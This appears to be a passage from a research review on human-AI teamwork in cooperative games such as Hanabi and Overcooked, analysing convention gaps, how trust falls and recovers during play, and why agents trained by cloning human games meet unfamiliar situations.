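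Learned agents can have large gaps. Fukushima and colleagues also ran the Off-Belief Learning agents from section 2, which at level 1 read past actions only for their literal content. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 at levels 2 to 5. Agents at higher levels played riskier cards, with an average literal failure probability of 24% at level 5 compared with 8% at level 1, but they failed less often.

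The 10-point difference between people with human partners and people with AI partners is also hard to interpret, because the website's regulars know a common system, while the participants in the 2017 experiment were different people and probably less practised. Two of those 228 participants made 53% of the plays. Giving every participant equal weight lowers the gap with AI partners from 16.4 to 14.6 points, so these two did not cause it, but a typical participant played only two games.

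A larger gap does not mean better cooperation. Level 5 has a smaller gap than the human pairs but averages about 24 points per game, well above their 18.5. A cautious team that plays only safe cards has a gap of zero and never loses a life.

Which group has the higher average score depends on the scoring rule. If a team that loses all three lives scores 0, AI pairs averaged 10.7 points and human-AI teams averaged 7.2. If the cards on the stacks still count, AI pairs averaged 11.7 and human-AI teams averaged 12.1. The first rule lowers the human-AI average more because those teams lost their third life in 57% of games, compared with 26% for AI pairs.

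### The same people with different agents

Comparisons within the 2017 experiment are more reliable because Eger and colleagues randomly selected one of three agents for each game. Intentional, mentioned in section 3, chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as instructions to play or discard. Outer gives the person information they lack, starting with playable cards, but does not account for how they will interpret it.

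| Partner | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) | Failures on plays made right after the agent's hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents, but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. This was not because different people played with different agents. Among participants who played at least three games with each agent being compared, all 22 had a larger gap with Full than with Outer, and 20 of 21 had a larger gap with Intentional than with Outer.

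Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other two agents' hints did. But only 44% of the cards it pointed out were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. The most likely explanation is that people took a hint as a suggestion to play the card, which was often wrong with Outer.

AI-only scores would not have warned anyone about this. Under the strict scoring rule, people averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. With a copy of itself, Intentional scores 12.6, while another program built on Outer's design scores about 14.4. (Nobody has checked that the two Outer programs play alike, so this is only suggestive.)

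Some of the clearest failures involved cards that no hint had pointed to. Human pairs on the website played 484 such cards, with a literal failure probability of 68.5%, and failed 22% of the time. People with AI partners played 778, with a similar literal failure probability of 72%, but failed 84% of the time and so lost more lives than literal chance predicts.

Human pairs also seem to have known when to pass over the card that looked safest. On turns when they played a card, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they chose. With Outer, the two rates were almost the same, at 36% and 34%.

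### The conventions behind the numbers

Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2023) described human conventions qualitatively in *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*. Fukushima and colleagues note that those conventions overlap with some likely sources of the gap with human partners: playing the newest card, hinting only at cards that the team will eventually play, and inferring meaning from when a hint is given. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives another example, discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest.

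How much of this a person knows depends on whom they have played with. *The depth of hanabi* (2023), a blog post by an experienced player, describes casual games at a summer maths camp. The group played cards from left to right, took a hint to mean "play all", and used some version of the finesse (section 2), in which a hint about one card prompts a player to play another. The author later joined the H-Group, whose published conventions the website's community uses.

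Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, split the gap by situation to find out which conventions people share with Off-Belief agents:

| Situation in which the player plays a card | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | Humans: share of plays | Humans: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint about that card | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
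| Right after a rank hint about that card | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
| Right after a colour hint about another card | 0.3% | +13.7 | 2.6% | +61.3 |
| Right after a rank hint about another card | 0.2% | +10.3 | 1.3% | +41.1 |

Both populations evidently treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card, and they do so equally well. This situation accounts for three quarters of level 5's gap. The populations differ most after hints about other cards. When people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about a different card, the literal failure probability was 70%, but only 6% of the plays failed. These plays look like the finesse, which level 5 hardly ever attempts, possibly because its training ties the meaning of a hint too closely to the cards it touches.

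The same pattern appeared in the 1,858 human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. These games come from the same website and community, so they confirm how trained players behave but not how most people do. Most participants who rated the Off-Belief agents in section 4 had little experience with Hanabi. An H-Group player who tries a finesse with one of those agents may rate it lower than they did.

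The size of a gap does not show how much a team's score depends on the convention behind it. Fukushima and Puphal tested this dependence by preventing level-5 agents from making certain plays. When the agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, they scored 2.0 points less per game, though they often played the card a turn later. When they could never play a card known only by its colour, they scored 5.8 points less.

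Blocking narrower situations one at a time lowered the score little more than blocking the same number of plays at random. Blocking the eight that contributed most to the gap all at once lowered it by 1.8 points, more than twice the total from blocking each of the eight separately. The agents seem to convey the same meaning in another way as long as one is available. Nobody has run this test on people, and records of past games cannot replace it.

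### Cooks who score without cooperating

In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so there is no failure probability to calculate. Biswas and colleagues instead use the interdependence measure from section 1 to find steps that depend on the other cook. They describe each action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true, and count an exchange when one cook's action makes true a fact that the other's later action requires. An exchange is constructive if the object ends up as part of the goal, such as an onion that goes into a finished soup, and neither cook gets back something they had already held in the same state.

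Scores closely followed constructive exchanges in Forced Coordination, as section 1 reported, but much of that relation follows from the layout. (Five of the 36 participants took part in a pilot, which left 31 for the main study.) For each soup, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter, so every 20 points should need four exchanges:

| Partner in Forced Coordination | Average score with people | Exchanges needed for that score | Exchanges counted |
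|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 44.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

HSP is another agent that trained with a varied population of partners. In this kitchen, counting exchanges is almost the same as counting soups, so the measure adds very little information beyond the score.

Counting constructive exchanges becomes useful in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. COLE and HSP each scored 120, or six soups, when paired with copies of themselves, but the COLE pair averaged about ten constructive exchanges and the HSP pair fewer than two. MEP scored 100 with its copy and made about one exchange in the entire game. A team can do this if each cook makes their own soups. The best teams of a person and MEP scored 80 and averaged 1.3 constructive exchanges.

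Working separately may be sensible with an unfamiliar partner, but it is a fault when the partner is trying to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues wrote a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner to cook and serve. MEP averaged 43 points with it and COLE averaged 36. HSP and FCP ignored the onions and scored zero, which could not have been predicted from their scores of 120 and 60 with copies of themselves.

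When playing with people in Counter Circuit, the agents failed to act on between 70% (COLE) and 98% (FCP) of what the researchers count as attempts to coordinate. In Forced Coordination, the figures were around 40%. However, the researchers define an attempt broadly, as any action the partner could build on, including putting an onion on the counter. A person who put an onion down only to free their hands for a dish would be recorded as making a failed attempt if the agent left it there.

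In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for constructive exchanges during training. The agents exchanged more, but their scores stayed about the same, which suggests that the extra cooperation neither helped nor hurt the team's soup production.

### Who delivers the soup

A team's score can also stay level while its members change how they share the work. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, built software for running experiments with people and AI agents and tested it in Overcooked's Cramped Room. Each participant played 20 games with the same partner, either another person or an agent trained by self-play. After exclusions, the study had 23 human-agent pairs and 18 human pairs.

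The agent delivered an average of 7.5 dishes per game with a copy of itself, and substantially fewer with people. Over the 20 games, human pairs improved steadily, while teams with the agent showed no significant change. But the people in those teams delivered a growing share of the dishes. Since the total stayed flat, the agent must have been delivering fewer, and the people were taking over part of its work.

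McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the task alone, which hid any learning by the human participants. They also think people may prefer delivering dishes to loading onions. Other explanations fit equally well. As participants got faster, they may have reached the finished soup first. Participants also earned three cents per dish delivered, and some may have thought only their own deliveries counted.

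Delivery is also only the last step in making a soup, so if the agent loads all three onions and the person carries the dish to the serving point, the delivery counts as the person's. The researchers present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive study. They also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the contrast with human pairs is weaker evidence than the trend within the teams.

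### From moves to motives

Researchers can use records like these to find a partner whose hints people misread, or a cook who ignores offered onions, even when the average score looks acceptable. Working out why a player made a particular move is much harder. Someone who plays an untouched card right after a hint about another card may be responding to a finesse, following a habit of playing the newest card, or gambling because they have given up on the game. Fukushima and colleagues acknowledge that the convention gap cannot distinguish a player who reads hints as instructions from one with a fixed habit that the partner has learned to exploit. They propose swapping partners to find out, because a habit would persist with a new partner even where it no longer works.

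Reduced effort is especially easy to misread. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded participants who did nothing on at least 97.5% of their turns or who left the web page for 90% of a game. This is a reasonable way to remove people who were never paying attention, but a participant who had decided that the agent would manage without them or was hopeless could leave the same record. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask participants about their partner during play, or change how the partner behaves and see whether effort changes.

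## How loss of trust during play changes human effort and strategy

Siu and colleagues proposed the first explanation in section 1, that people who lose trust in a partner during play may change their effort or strategy. They could not test it in their own experiment because participants rated their trust only after a block of four games, too late to show the effect of any particular move.

Spelled out, the idea has four steps:

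1. The partner makes a move that is bad, or only looks bad.
2. The person trusts the partner less.
3. The person relies on the partner less, for example by taking over its work or refusing risky plays, or stops trying altogether.
4. The team scores less than it would have if the person had carried on as before.

Experiments give good evidence that a partner's behaviour can lower trust, and some evidence that people then play differently. They give much less evidence that scores fall as a result, partly because relying less on a bad partner can be the right choice.

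### A worked example in Hanabi

Suppose a partner points out one of your cards, and you have to decide whether to play it. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the partner follows the convention that a hint means "play this", the card is playable with probability 0.9. If not, the probability is 0.4. Let $t$ be your trust, which here means the probability you give to the partner following the convention. Your estimate that the card is playable is then

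$$0.9\,t+0.4\,(1-t)=0.4+0.5\,t$$

You play a card only if this estimate is above 0.65, so you need $t$ to be above 0.5. You start at $t=0.8$, which gives an estimate of 0.80, and you play the card. It fails. A failure has probability 0.1 if the partner follows the convention and 0.6 if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule your new trust is

$$t'=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6}=0.4$$

The estimate for the next hinted card is now 0.60, and you leave it in your hand.

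| Results of hinted cards so far | Trust | Estimate for the next card | Do you play it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| One success | 0.90 | 0.85 | Yes |
| One failure | 0.40 | 0.60 | No |
| One success, then one failure | 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes |

A success raises trust by 0.1 and a failure lowers it by 0.4, even though you are weighing the evidence correctly. A success and a failure together would leave your trust at 0.60 in either order, but if the failure comes first, you stop playing hinted cards, so the success that would have restored your trust may never happen. You might still discard the next card and see that it was playable. Even a partner that always follows the convention will fail on its first hint one time in ten, and you will then stop playing the cards it hints.

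Two agents might each give ten hints, nine good and one bad, but one gives the bad hint first and the other gives it last. An AI partner that plays every hinted card would get nine cards onto the stacks with either agent. A human who stops following hints after a bad one would get nine with the second agent and none with the first. Because the AI-only scores are equal, a developer couldn't detect the first agent's problem from them.

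A copy of the agent acts like a partner whose trust is fixed at $t=1$, because both copies learned the same convention. Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1, so no number of failures would make the copy stop acting on hints. A programmer could build an AI partner that updates its trust as people do, but would need to know how far people's trust falls after a failure and at what point they stop acting on hints.

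The team also loses a life when a play fails, so a careful player might want better odds before playing another card without trusting their partner any less. If people play fewer hinted cards after a failure, that alone doesn't show that they lost trust.

Losing trust doesn't always lower the score. Players are right to ignore hints from a partner that doesn't follow the convention, and people may even be too slow to do so. In the experiment with the agent Outer in section 5, for example, people kept playing cards after its hints even though many of those plays failed. They would probably have lost fewer lives by trusting Outer less.

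### Effort after an untrustworthy partner

Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, measured trust and effort in the same game. A person and an agent together had to transcribe 6 spoken words in the first round, then 8, 10, 12 and 14 in the next four. Each chose how many to do without knowing the other's choice, and neither could do the whole task alone. After each round the person learned how many words the agent had done and whether the team had succeeded.

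Each word cost the player who chose it 1 unit. If the team finished the task, it earned 1.75 units per required word, split equally, which came to 5.25 units each for the six-word task. A person who did three words kept 2.25 units and a person who did four kept 1.25. If the team fell short, both earned nothing and still paid for their own words. A player who doubted their partner could therefore give up 1 unit to do an extra word and reduce the risk of falling short.

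The analysis covered 200 people recruited online, each of whom played two games. In the first game, 98 of them had a trustworthy agent as a partner, which did half the work and added a word after each failure. The others had an untrustworthy agent, which began by doing half and then sometimes did less, especially if the person had just done more than their share. In the second game, everyone played with the same kind of agent, which predicted how much the person would do and did the rest.

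After the first round with the new agent, people who had come from the untrustworthy partner trusted it slightly less (4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.33). In the second round they did 59% of the work and the other group did 53%. The two groups ended the second game like this:

| Average over the second game | After a trustworthy partner | After an untrustworthy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 5 | 4.76 | 4.59 |
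| Words done beyond what the tasks needed | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| The person's payoff | 14.5 | 10.6 |
| The team's payoff | 31.8 | 27.0 |

The lower trust, the extra work and the lower payoff all fit the idea that distrust makes people take over work and costs the team points. But the surplus words explain only about 1.8 of the 4.8 units that separate the team payoffs. Most of the rest must come from failed tasks, and there the difference between the groups was not significant at the usual 5% level. (The paper's text lists 156 failures for the group with the untrustworthy first partner, but its table implies about 42, and only the smaller number fits the payoffs.)

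People who did more work failed more often. They also varied more in how much they did, which probably made them harder to predict. The agent did less when it expected a person to do a lot, so the team fell short if the person then did less than expected. A person who doesn't rely on the partner does more, and an adaptive partner responds by doing less, so distrust can cause the low effort that the person feared.

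The timing fits the trust explanation less well, because the gap in trust shrank over the game while the gap in effort was as large in the fifth round as in the second. People may have learned from the first game how many words a partner usually does and kept acting on that expectation, whatever they felt about the new agent. The experiment also had no group with a neutral first partner, so part of the difference may come from people relaxing after a good partner. The share of the work done by people who had a good first partner fell from 60% to 53% between the first two rounds, while the other group's share showed no significant change.

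This case also differs in two important ways from the one Siu and colleagues describe. First, the distrust carried over from an earlier partner, whereas they suggest that people lose trust in their current partner. Second, players paid for their own words, so each could gain by leaving work to the other. In Hanabi and Overcooked, a partner can't exploit a cautious player in that way, and extra effort doesn't itself lose points.

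### An AI replaces a teammate

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) reports an experiment in which teams of two played Dash and Dine, a one-minute game from Super Mario Party in which players collect the ingredients for a recipe. Two teams played on the same screen, where their characters could crash into each other, and players shared a bonus if their team did well. Each of the 110 teams played 12 rounds. After the sixth round, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams. Kogut describes the design in a Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024).

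Playing alone, the AI collected more ingredients per round than people did (7.5 versus 6.4). But in the first round after the change, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The difference halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last. Over all six rounds, teams with an AI collected about three fewer ingredients per team.

According to the paper's abstract, automation also reduced team trust and individual effort. Kogut bases this partly on questionnaires from the middle and end of the experiment, which also showed that 84% of people preferred their human teammates. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* adds that people bumped into each other more and were individually less productive. People who keep colliding collect less even when they try just as hard, so lower productivity is weak evidence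 of lower effort.

Any new teammate might disrupt a team, so the researchers planned to have a human newcomer replace a member of some teams, according to their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists register experiments in advance. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that only an AI newcomer also disrupted the all-human team playing alongside. That suggests the AI affected coordination in a way that a human newcomer didn't. It doesn't show that distrust was the reason, since the neighbouring players may have found the AI's movements harder to anticipate.

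Distrust of the AI did not always go with lower scores. Teams with an AI had caught up by the last round, even though, according to Columbia Business School, people were more suspicious of AI after playing with it than before. Skilled players also disliked working with the AI, but their teams collected slightly more ingredients once they had it. If distrust were the main cause of the lower scores, the scores would probably have stayed low for as long as the distrust lasted, and skilled teams would have been affected too. It seems more likely that people needed a few minutes to learn how the AI moved, and that skilled players learned faster.

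People also improved with practice in the 2021 Hanabi experiment and the GAMMA study, though the scores of McDonald and Gonzalez's human-agent teams stayed flat. Lost trust can still hurt a team whose score is rising, because a person can get better at the game while making less use of the partner. But since people can improve with practice, a drop in a one-minute game may not predict how the same team would do after an hour.

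### Taking control after a bad move

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* used "hand-and-brain" chess, where one partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the other (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. Before each turn, the human picked a role and the AI partner took the other, so people could change how much they relied on the AI every turn. The AI imitates the play of an intermediate club player, including mistakes.

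In interviews, some of the 21 players described almost all the steps from losing trust in the AI to playing differently. One lost a knight early on and then switched to limiting what the AI could do. Another called the AI's moves either reasonable or "really, really stupid", tried to force it to do what he or she wanted, and suspected that it could make good decisions but was choosing not to. But a third player became more confident as the game went on, and a fourth couldn't judge the AI's moves but kept relying on it because it might see further ahead.

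The researchers analysed 992 role choices, of which 341 were switches. Moves made after a switch were worse, losing an average of 79 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn, as judged by a strong chess program), compared with 60 when the player kept the same role. After allowing for differences between players, the expected loss was 29% higher after a switch. Players also looked around the board more before switching, but the surprise on their faces, as estimated by software, did not differ between the turns before a switch and other turns.

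This doesn't show that lost trust led to worse moves. The analysis treats all switches the same, whether the player was taking control from the AI or handing it over, and players gave many other reasons for switching, such as lack of time or too many options. A confusing position could make someone switch and also make a good move harder to find. The researchers checked how critical each position was before the choice and found no significant difference, but their measure may not capture what a club player finds confusing. They asked about trust only after the game, so nobody can match a fall in trust to a particular switch.

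People may also take over by doing more in the same role. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people with an AI teammate made significantly more control movements than people in all-human teams at every level of difficulty, and their teams did worse. The researchers think these people were overcompensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings and that this disrupted the team's coordination. That is plausible, but an AI teammate that flies or steers awkwardly would also force people to make more corrections, however much they trusted it.

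### Trust after a refusal

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked players about their trust in a robot teammate nine times during a game of roughly 20 minutes. The 38 participants searched a burning building with the robot on a computer screen. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help because it was evacuating someone out of the player's sight. Half the participants got the message "I'm busy," while the other half were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

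| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Right after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With the explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by nearly half in one group and by 40% in the other. The explanation did little to reduce this loss, but it was followed by a stronger recovery. People who had received it regained almost all of their lost trust, while the others regained about half. The size of this difference is uncertain with 19 people per group, though the difference was statistically significant at the end of the game ($p=0.026$).

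The robot's refusal was a good decision that looked bad to someone who couldn't see the reason. An agent's sound but puzzling move in Hanabi can look bad in the same way. The rules don't let the agent explain itself, so its partner would be like the people who were told only "I'm busy", unless the reason became clear later in the game.

The experiment can't show whether less trusting players behaved differently. Players had to call the robot for the shared fires whatever they thought of it, so they had little room to rely on it less. Webb and colleagues list this limited choice as a weakness of their study. Every player was also refused, so the fall in trust is measured only by comparing players before and after, while the effect of the explanation is measured by comparing groups.

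### What people believe before the first move

Some people distrust an AI partner before it has done anything. This distrust could lower a team's score from the first turn, even if trust does not fall during play. To separate initial distrust from trust lost during play, researchers can vary what people know or believe about who their partner is.

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people played economic games, some with mixed motives, and sometimes knew that an AI had made the other side's decision. In a trust game, where a player can gain by relying on the other but risks losing out, 62% trusted the AI and 73% trusted a human. In a coordination game, which is closer to Hanabi because players need to anticipate one another, people's choices were less predictable when the decision came from an AI (0.60 compared with 0.69), and payoffs were 8.7% lower.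 Expected payoffs did not fall when people didn't know whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, so the drop seems to result from knowing that an AI was involved.

*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* studied teams in which some people believed their third teammate was artificial. These people did worse overall than those who believed the teammate was human, but significantly better on the hardest task. If people expect an AI to be good at difficult things, believing they have an AI teammate may sometimes help, although the researchers note that this result differs from earlier work.

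*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), by contrast, reports that labelling a teammate as human or AI had little effect. In its game, people decided how much to contribute to a group, again with individual payoffs and not a shared score. The group's behaviour predicted how much they cooperated, but the label did not. Ratings of trust, fairness and cohesion were also similar under both labels, though people with an AI-labelled teammate felt slightly less need to do what the group expected.

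This is good evidence against the view that people always hold back with an AI, but weaker evidence about trust. Players saw only anonymous group totals, so they couldn't have blamed a particular teammate for a low contribution. In two-player Hanabi, both players know who gave a bad hint. In the group study, people who reported more trust contributed more, especially in groups with an AI label. But the researchers asked about trust after the game, so people may have trusted the group because cooperation had gone well.

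Prior beliefs can't explain the Hanabi ratings in section 4 very well either. All of those participants knew they were playing with bots but didn't know which ones, so a general distrust of AI should have lowered every agent's ratings about equally. The differences in ratings must come mainly from how the agents played. A prior belief could still affect how quickly people give up. In the worked example, someone who starts with a trust of 0.6 instead of 0.8 would also play the first hinted card, but a failure would lower their trust to 0.2. They would then need two successes in a row before they trusted the hints again.

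### How to test the whole chain

A convincing test would assign the partner's errors at random. Experimenters could program a Hanabi agent to follow a convention that its human partner has learned and practised. In each game, they would choose one turn on which the agent is about to point out a playable card, then toss a coin to decide whether it does so or points out an unplayable card in the same hand. After that turn, the agent would follow the same rules in both kinds of game, and the deck would be in the same order.

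The experimenters should measure trust after every hint. They could let participants bet small sums on whether the hinted card is playable, rather than ask how much they trust the agent. The bets would give a probability to compare with the worked example and give participants a reason to answer honestly. Stopping to bet might make people think harder about their partner, so some participants should play without betting.

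The experimenters could measure how often people play hinted cards that carry a given risk if the hint is read literally, how long they take over each move, and how often they pass up a safe play. The first measure would show how cautious people are, and the last might show that someone has stopped trying. In an Overcooked version of the test, the experimenters would measure how many tasks each cook does and how long each spends idle.

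The bad hint must not damage the team's position in other ways. If the person plays the card and loses a life, the software could give back the life, restore the card and record no penalty. The two kinds of game would then be equally winnable, and any later difference would have to come from how the person reacted. As a check, the experimenters could run the same games with a fixed AI partner in the person's place. Write $D_{\text{human}}$ for the points a bad hint costs with people and $D_{\text{fixed}}$ for the points it costs with the fixed partner. The cost of the human reaction is

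$$D_{\text{human}}-D_{\text{fixed}}$$

If the software restores the position properly, $D_{\text{fixed}}$ should be close to zero.

This would still not prove that the reaction works through trust. A bad hint could also annoy people, or make them doubt that they have understood the convention. The experimenters need a way to change trust without changing the error. Borrowing a method from Webb and colleagues, they could follow half of the bad hints with a message that gives a believable reason for the hint. If people's bets recover and they go back to playing hinted cards, trust probably explains the reaction. If the bets recover but the play doesn't, something else is affecting how people play. In a third comparison, the software could announce that a random fault had changed the hint, so that people suffer the same setback but have no reason to blame their partner.

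Telling some participants that the partner is human and others that it is an AI would show how much their prior beliefs matter. Each person should also play perhaps ten games, since the losses in the Super Mario experiment lasted only a few rounds.

Such an experiment would need many games. If final scores have a standard deviation of 5 points (a guess), detecting a one-point drop with 80% power takes about 390 games with a bad hint and 390 without, and adding messages or labels would take more. Detecting a two-point drop would take about 100 of each. A first step that needs no new games would be to check, in those Siu and colleagues have already recorded, whether people acted on fewer hints after marking a move as questionable. Because nobody assigned those moves at random, this check could only show whether the full experiment is worth running.

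## What agents trained on human games do not see

A developer who doubts scores from AI-only tests could train an agent on records of people playing with each other. Siu and colleagues expect gaps in what such an agent learns, because people's basic reasoning keeps them out of certain situations (the second explanation from section 1). They had no access to the Hanabi agents they needed to test this, and the agents' developers cited difficulties with human data they had purchased. Other experiments bear on parts of the argument, as does a much older theory of why copied play goes wrong.

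### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning converts a record of games into examples, one per turn, that pair what the player could see with the move they made. A model learns to predict the moves, and its training does not use the game's score. In a new game, it plays the move it predicts is most likely.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone of human players on 235,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website BoardGameArena. The clone predicted 63.63% of the moves in games kept aside for testing. A wrong prediction isn't always a bad move, since a Hanabi player often has several reasonable options. The clone averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself, while the games in its training data averaged only 15.88. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the clone always choosing the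 most likely move. For example, if only one player in five would play a risky card in some position, the clone would never play it there.

The 63.63% applies to situations that people had got into, however. When a clone makes a slip, the next situation may be one that its human models avoided, so it has fewer examples to go on and is more likely to slip again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let $T$ be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the clone departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert visits. Then the total costs satisfy

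$$C(\text{clone})\le C(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon$$

The chance of at least one slip in $T$ steps is at most about $T\epsilon$, and a single slip can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about $T^2\epsilon$.

Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ at each step in familiar situations. If it recovers immediately, it makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big)$.

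| Steps in the game | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers | Limit set by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Researchers have used Overcooked games of both 200 and 400 timesteps. A clone that never recovers from a mistake takes nearly four times as many wrong steps in the longer games.

The bound $T^2\epsilon$ describes the worst case. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that some tasks reach this quadratic growth, but prove that the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if a good player could repair any slip within a few steps. For this second result, $\epsilon$ must be the clone's error rate in the situations the clone itself gets into. Recorded human games alone are not enough to measure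 that rate. The first bound is useless for a Hanabi clone that misses 36% of moves and takes about 32 turns, because $T^2\epsilon$ is then more than ten times the largest possible cost.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, collects the missing examples:

1. Train a clone on the expert's games.
2. Let the clone play, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
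4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone and repeat.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested its method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program that developers could query any number of times. A Hanabi developer would need a person patient enough to answer those queries.

### Three reasons a situation may be missing

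The bound assumes that only the clone's own mistakes change which situations arise. In a team, the partner's actions change them too. Even a clone that copied people perfectly would end up in unfamiliar situations with a partner who played unlike anyone in its data. That partner could be another AI on the team, or an agent that a developer is training with the clone as a stand-in for people.

"Situation" here means a kind of position, since exact positions almost never repeat. The Hanabi deck has about $10^{56}$ distinguishable orders, so nearly every recorded deal is unique. A clone handles a new deal by treating it like similar ones in its data, so it plays poorly when there are none.

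A partner may discard a card that the hints had shown to be playable. If this happened in 1 of 1,000 human games and in 1 of 10 games with an odd AI partner (both rates are invented), the clone would see about three examples in 3,000 human records, with a 5% chance of seeing none. It would face the situation about 300 times in 3,000 games with the odd partner.

If the clone responds badly and each bad response loses the team 10 points, its average score falls by 0.01 points with people and by 1 point with the odd partner. A developer who looked only at human games would not notice the problem. The 3,000 records contain about 195,000 moves, so getting all three examples wrong lowers the clone's accuracy by less than 0.002 percentage points.

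More records would help with a rare situation like this one. A set of 240,000 games should contain about 240 examples, but a model trained to be right on average may still give them little weight.

Collecting more human games does not help an agent learn about situations that people never create. For example, a record of human games may contain no partner who hints at random for a whole game, since even beginners hint with a purpose (section 2). But a developer cannot conclude from records that people never create a situation. One that is absent from 3,000 games could still occur in as many as 1 in 1,000 human games, by the usual 95% standard, and its absence cannot be used to estimate how often it would occur with an AI.

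Other situations do arise among people, but games that contain them can be lost before training. For example, Bard and colleagues noticed informally that players in online game rooms tend to leave once a perfect score is impossible, such as when both copies of the green 2 have been discarded. Suppose 40 of every 100 games reach such a point and the players abandon 30 of those. Only 10 of the 70 finished games then show how people carry on, so these games make up 14% of the finished games, compared with 40% of all games. An agent trained on finished games gets little practice at throwing away green cards that have become worthless. The 10 remaining games also come from unusually patient players, who may play differently from those who left.

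The choice of site can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues kept every BoardGameArena game from a certain period, including bad ones, but note that experts tend to play on other sites. The 1,858 games mentioned in section 1 come from such a site and have the opposite bias. Their lowest score is 13, so if lost games count as zero, the set contains no game in which a team lost its third life.

Playing with an AI seems to change which situations arise. In the game records from section 5, people's plays failed far more often with AI partners than with human ones, so positions with only one life left must have been much more common. This fits Siu and colleagues' argument, although the people who played with AI partners were not the same people who played with human ones.

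A better test would have the same people play both with each other and with an agent. Researchers could train a clone on the human-only games and check how well it predicts those people's moves with the agent. Lower accuracy could mean that the situations were new, or that people had changed how they played in familiar ones, perhaps because they had lost trust. Comparing accuracy only in situations that occur in both sets of games would help separate these explanations.

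### Cyclone and the Johns Hopkins challenge

In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) held an internal contest for Hanabi agents that play well with strangers. Staff entered four agents, and the organisers added three existing ones, including an Off-Belief Learning agent. Under the contest's design, 21 people played two games with each agent. Players knew the agents only by labels such as "Agent A", and the agents could not use information from earlier games.

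The winner was Cyclone, which Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, built around a clone of himself. Cyclone rates each legal action on 12 factors that people attend to, such as whether it plays a playable card. If $h_k$ is the probability that the action brings about factor $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that factor, the action's value is

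$$\sum_{k=1}^{12}h_k w_k$$

and Cyclone takes the action with the highest value. (One factor counts hint tokens and isn't a probability.) In Kantack's simplified example with two factors, a safe discard has weight 0.1 and a successful play has weight 1. A card that is certainly safe to discard and has a 50% chance of being playable is then worth 0.1 as a discard and 0.5 as a play, so the agent plays it.

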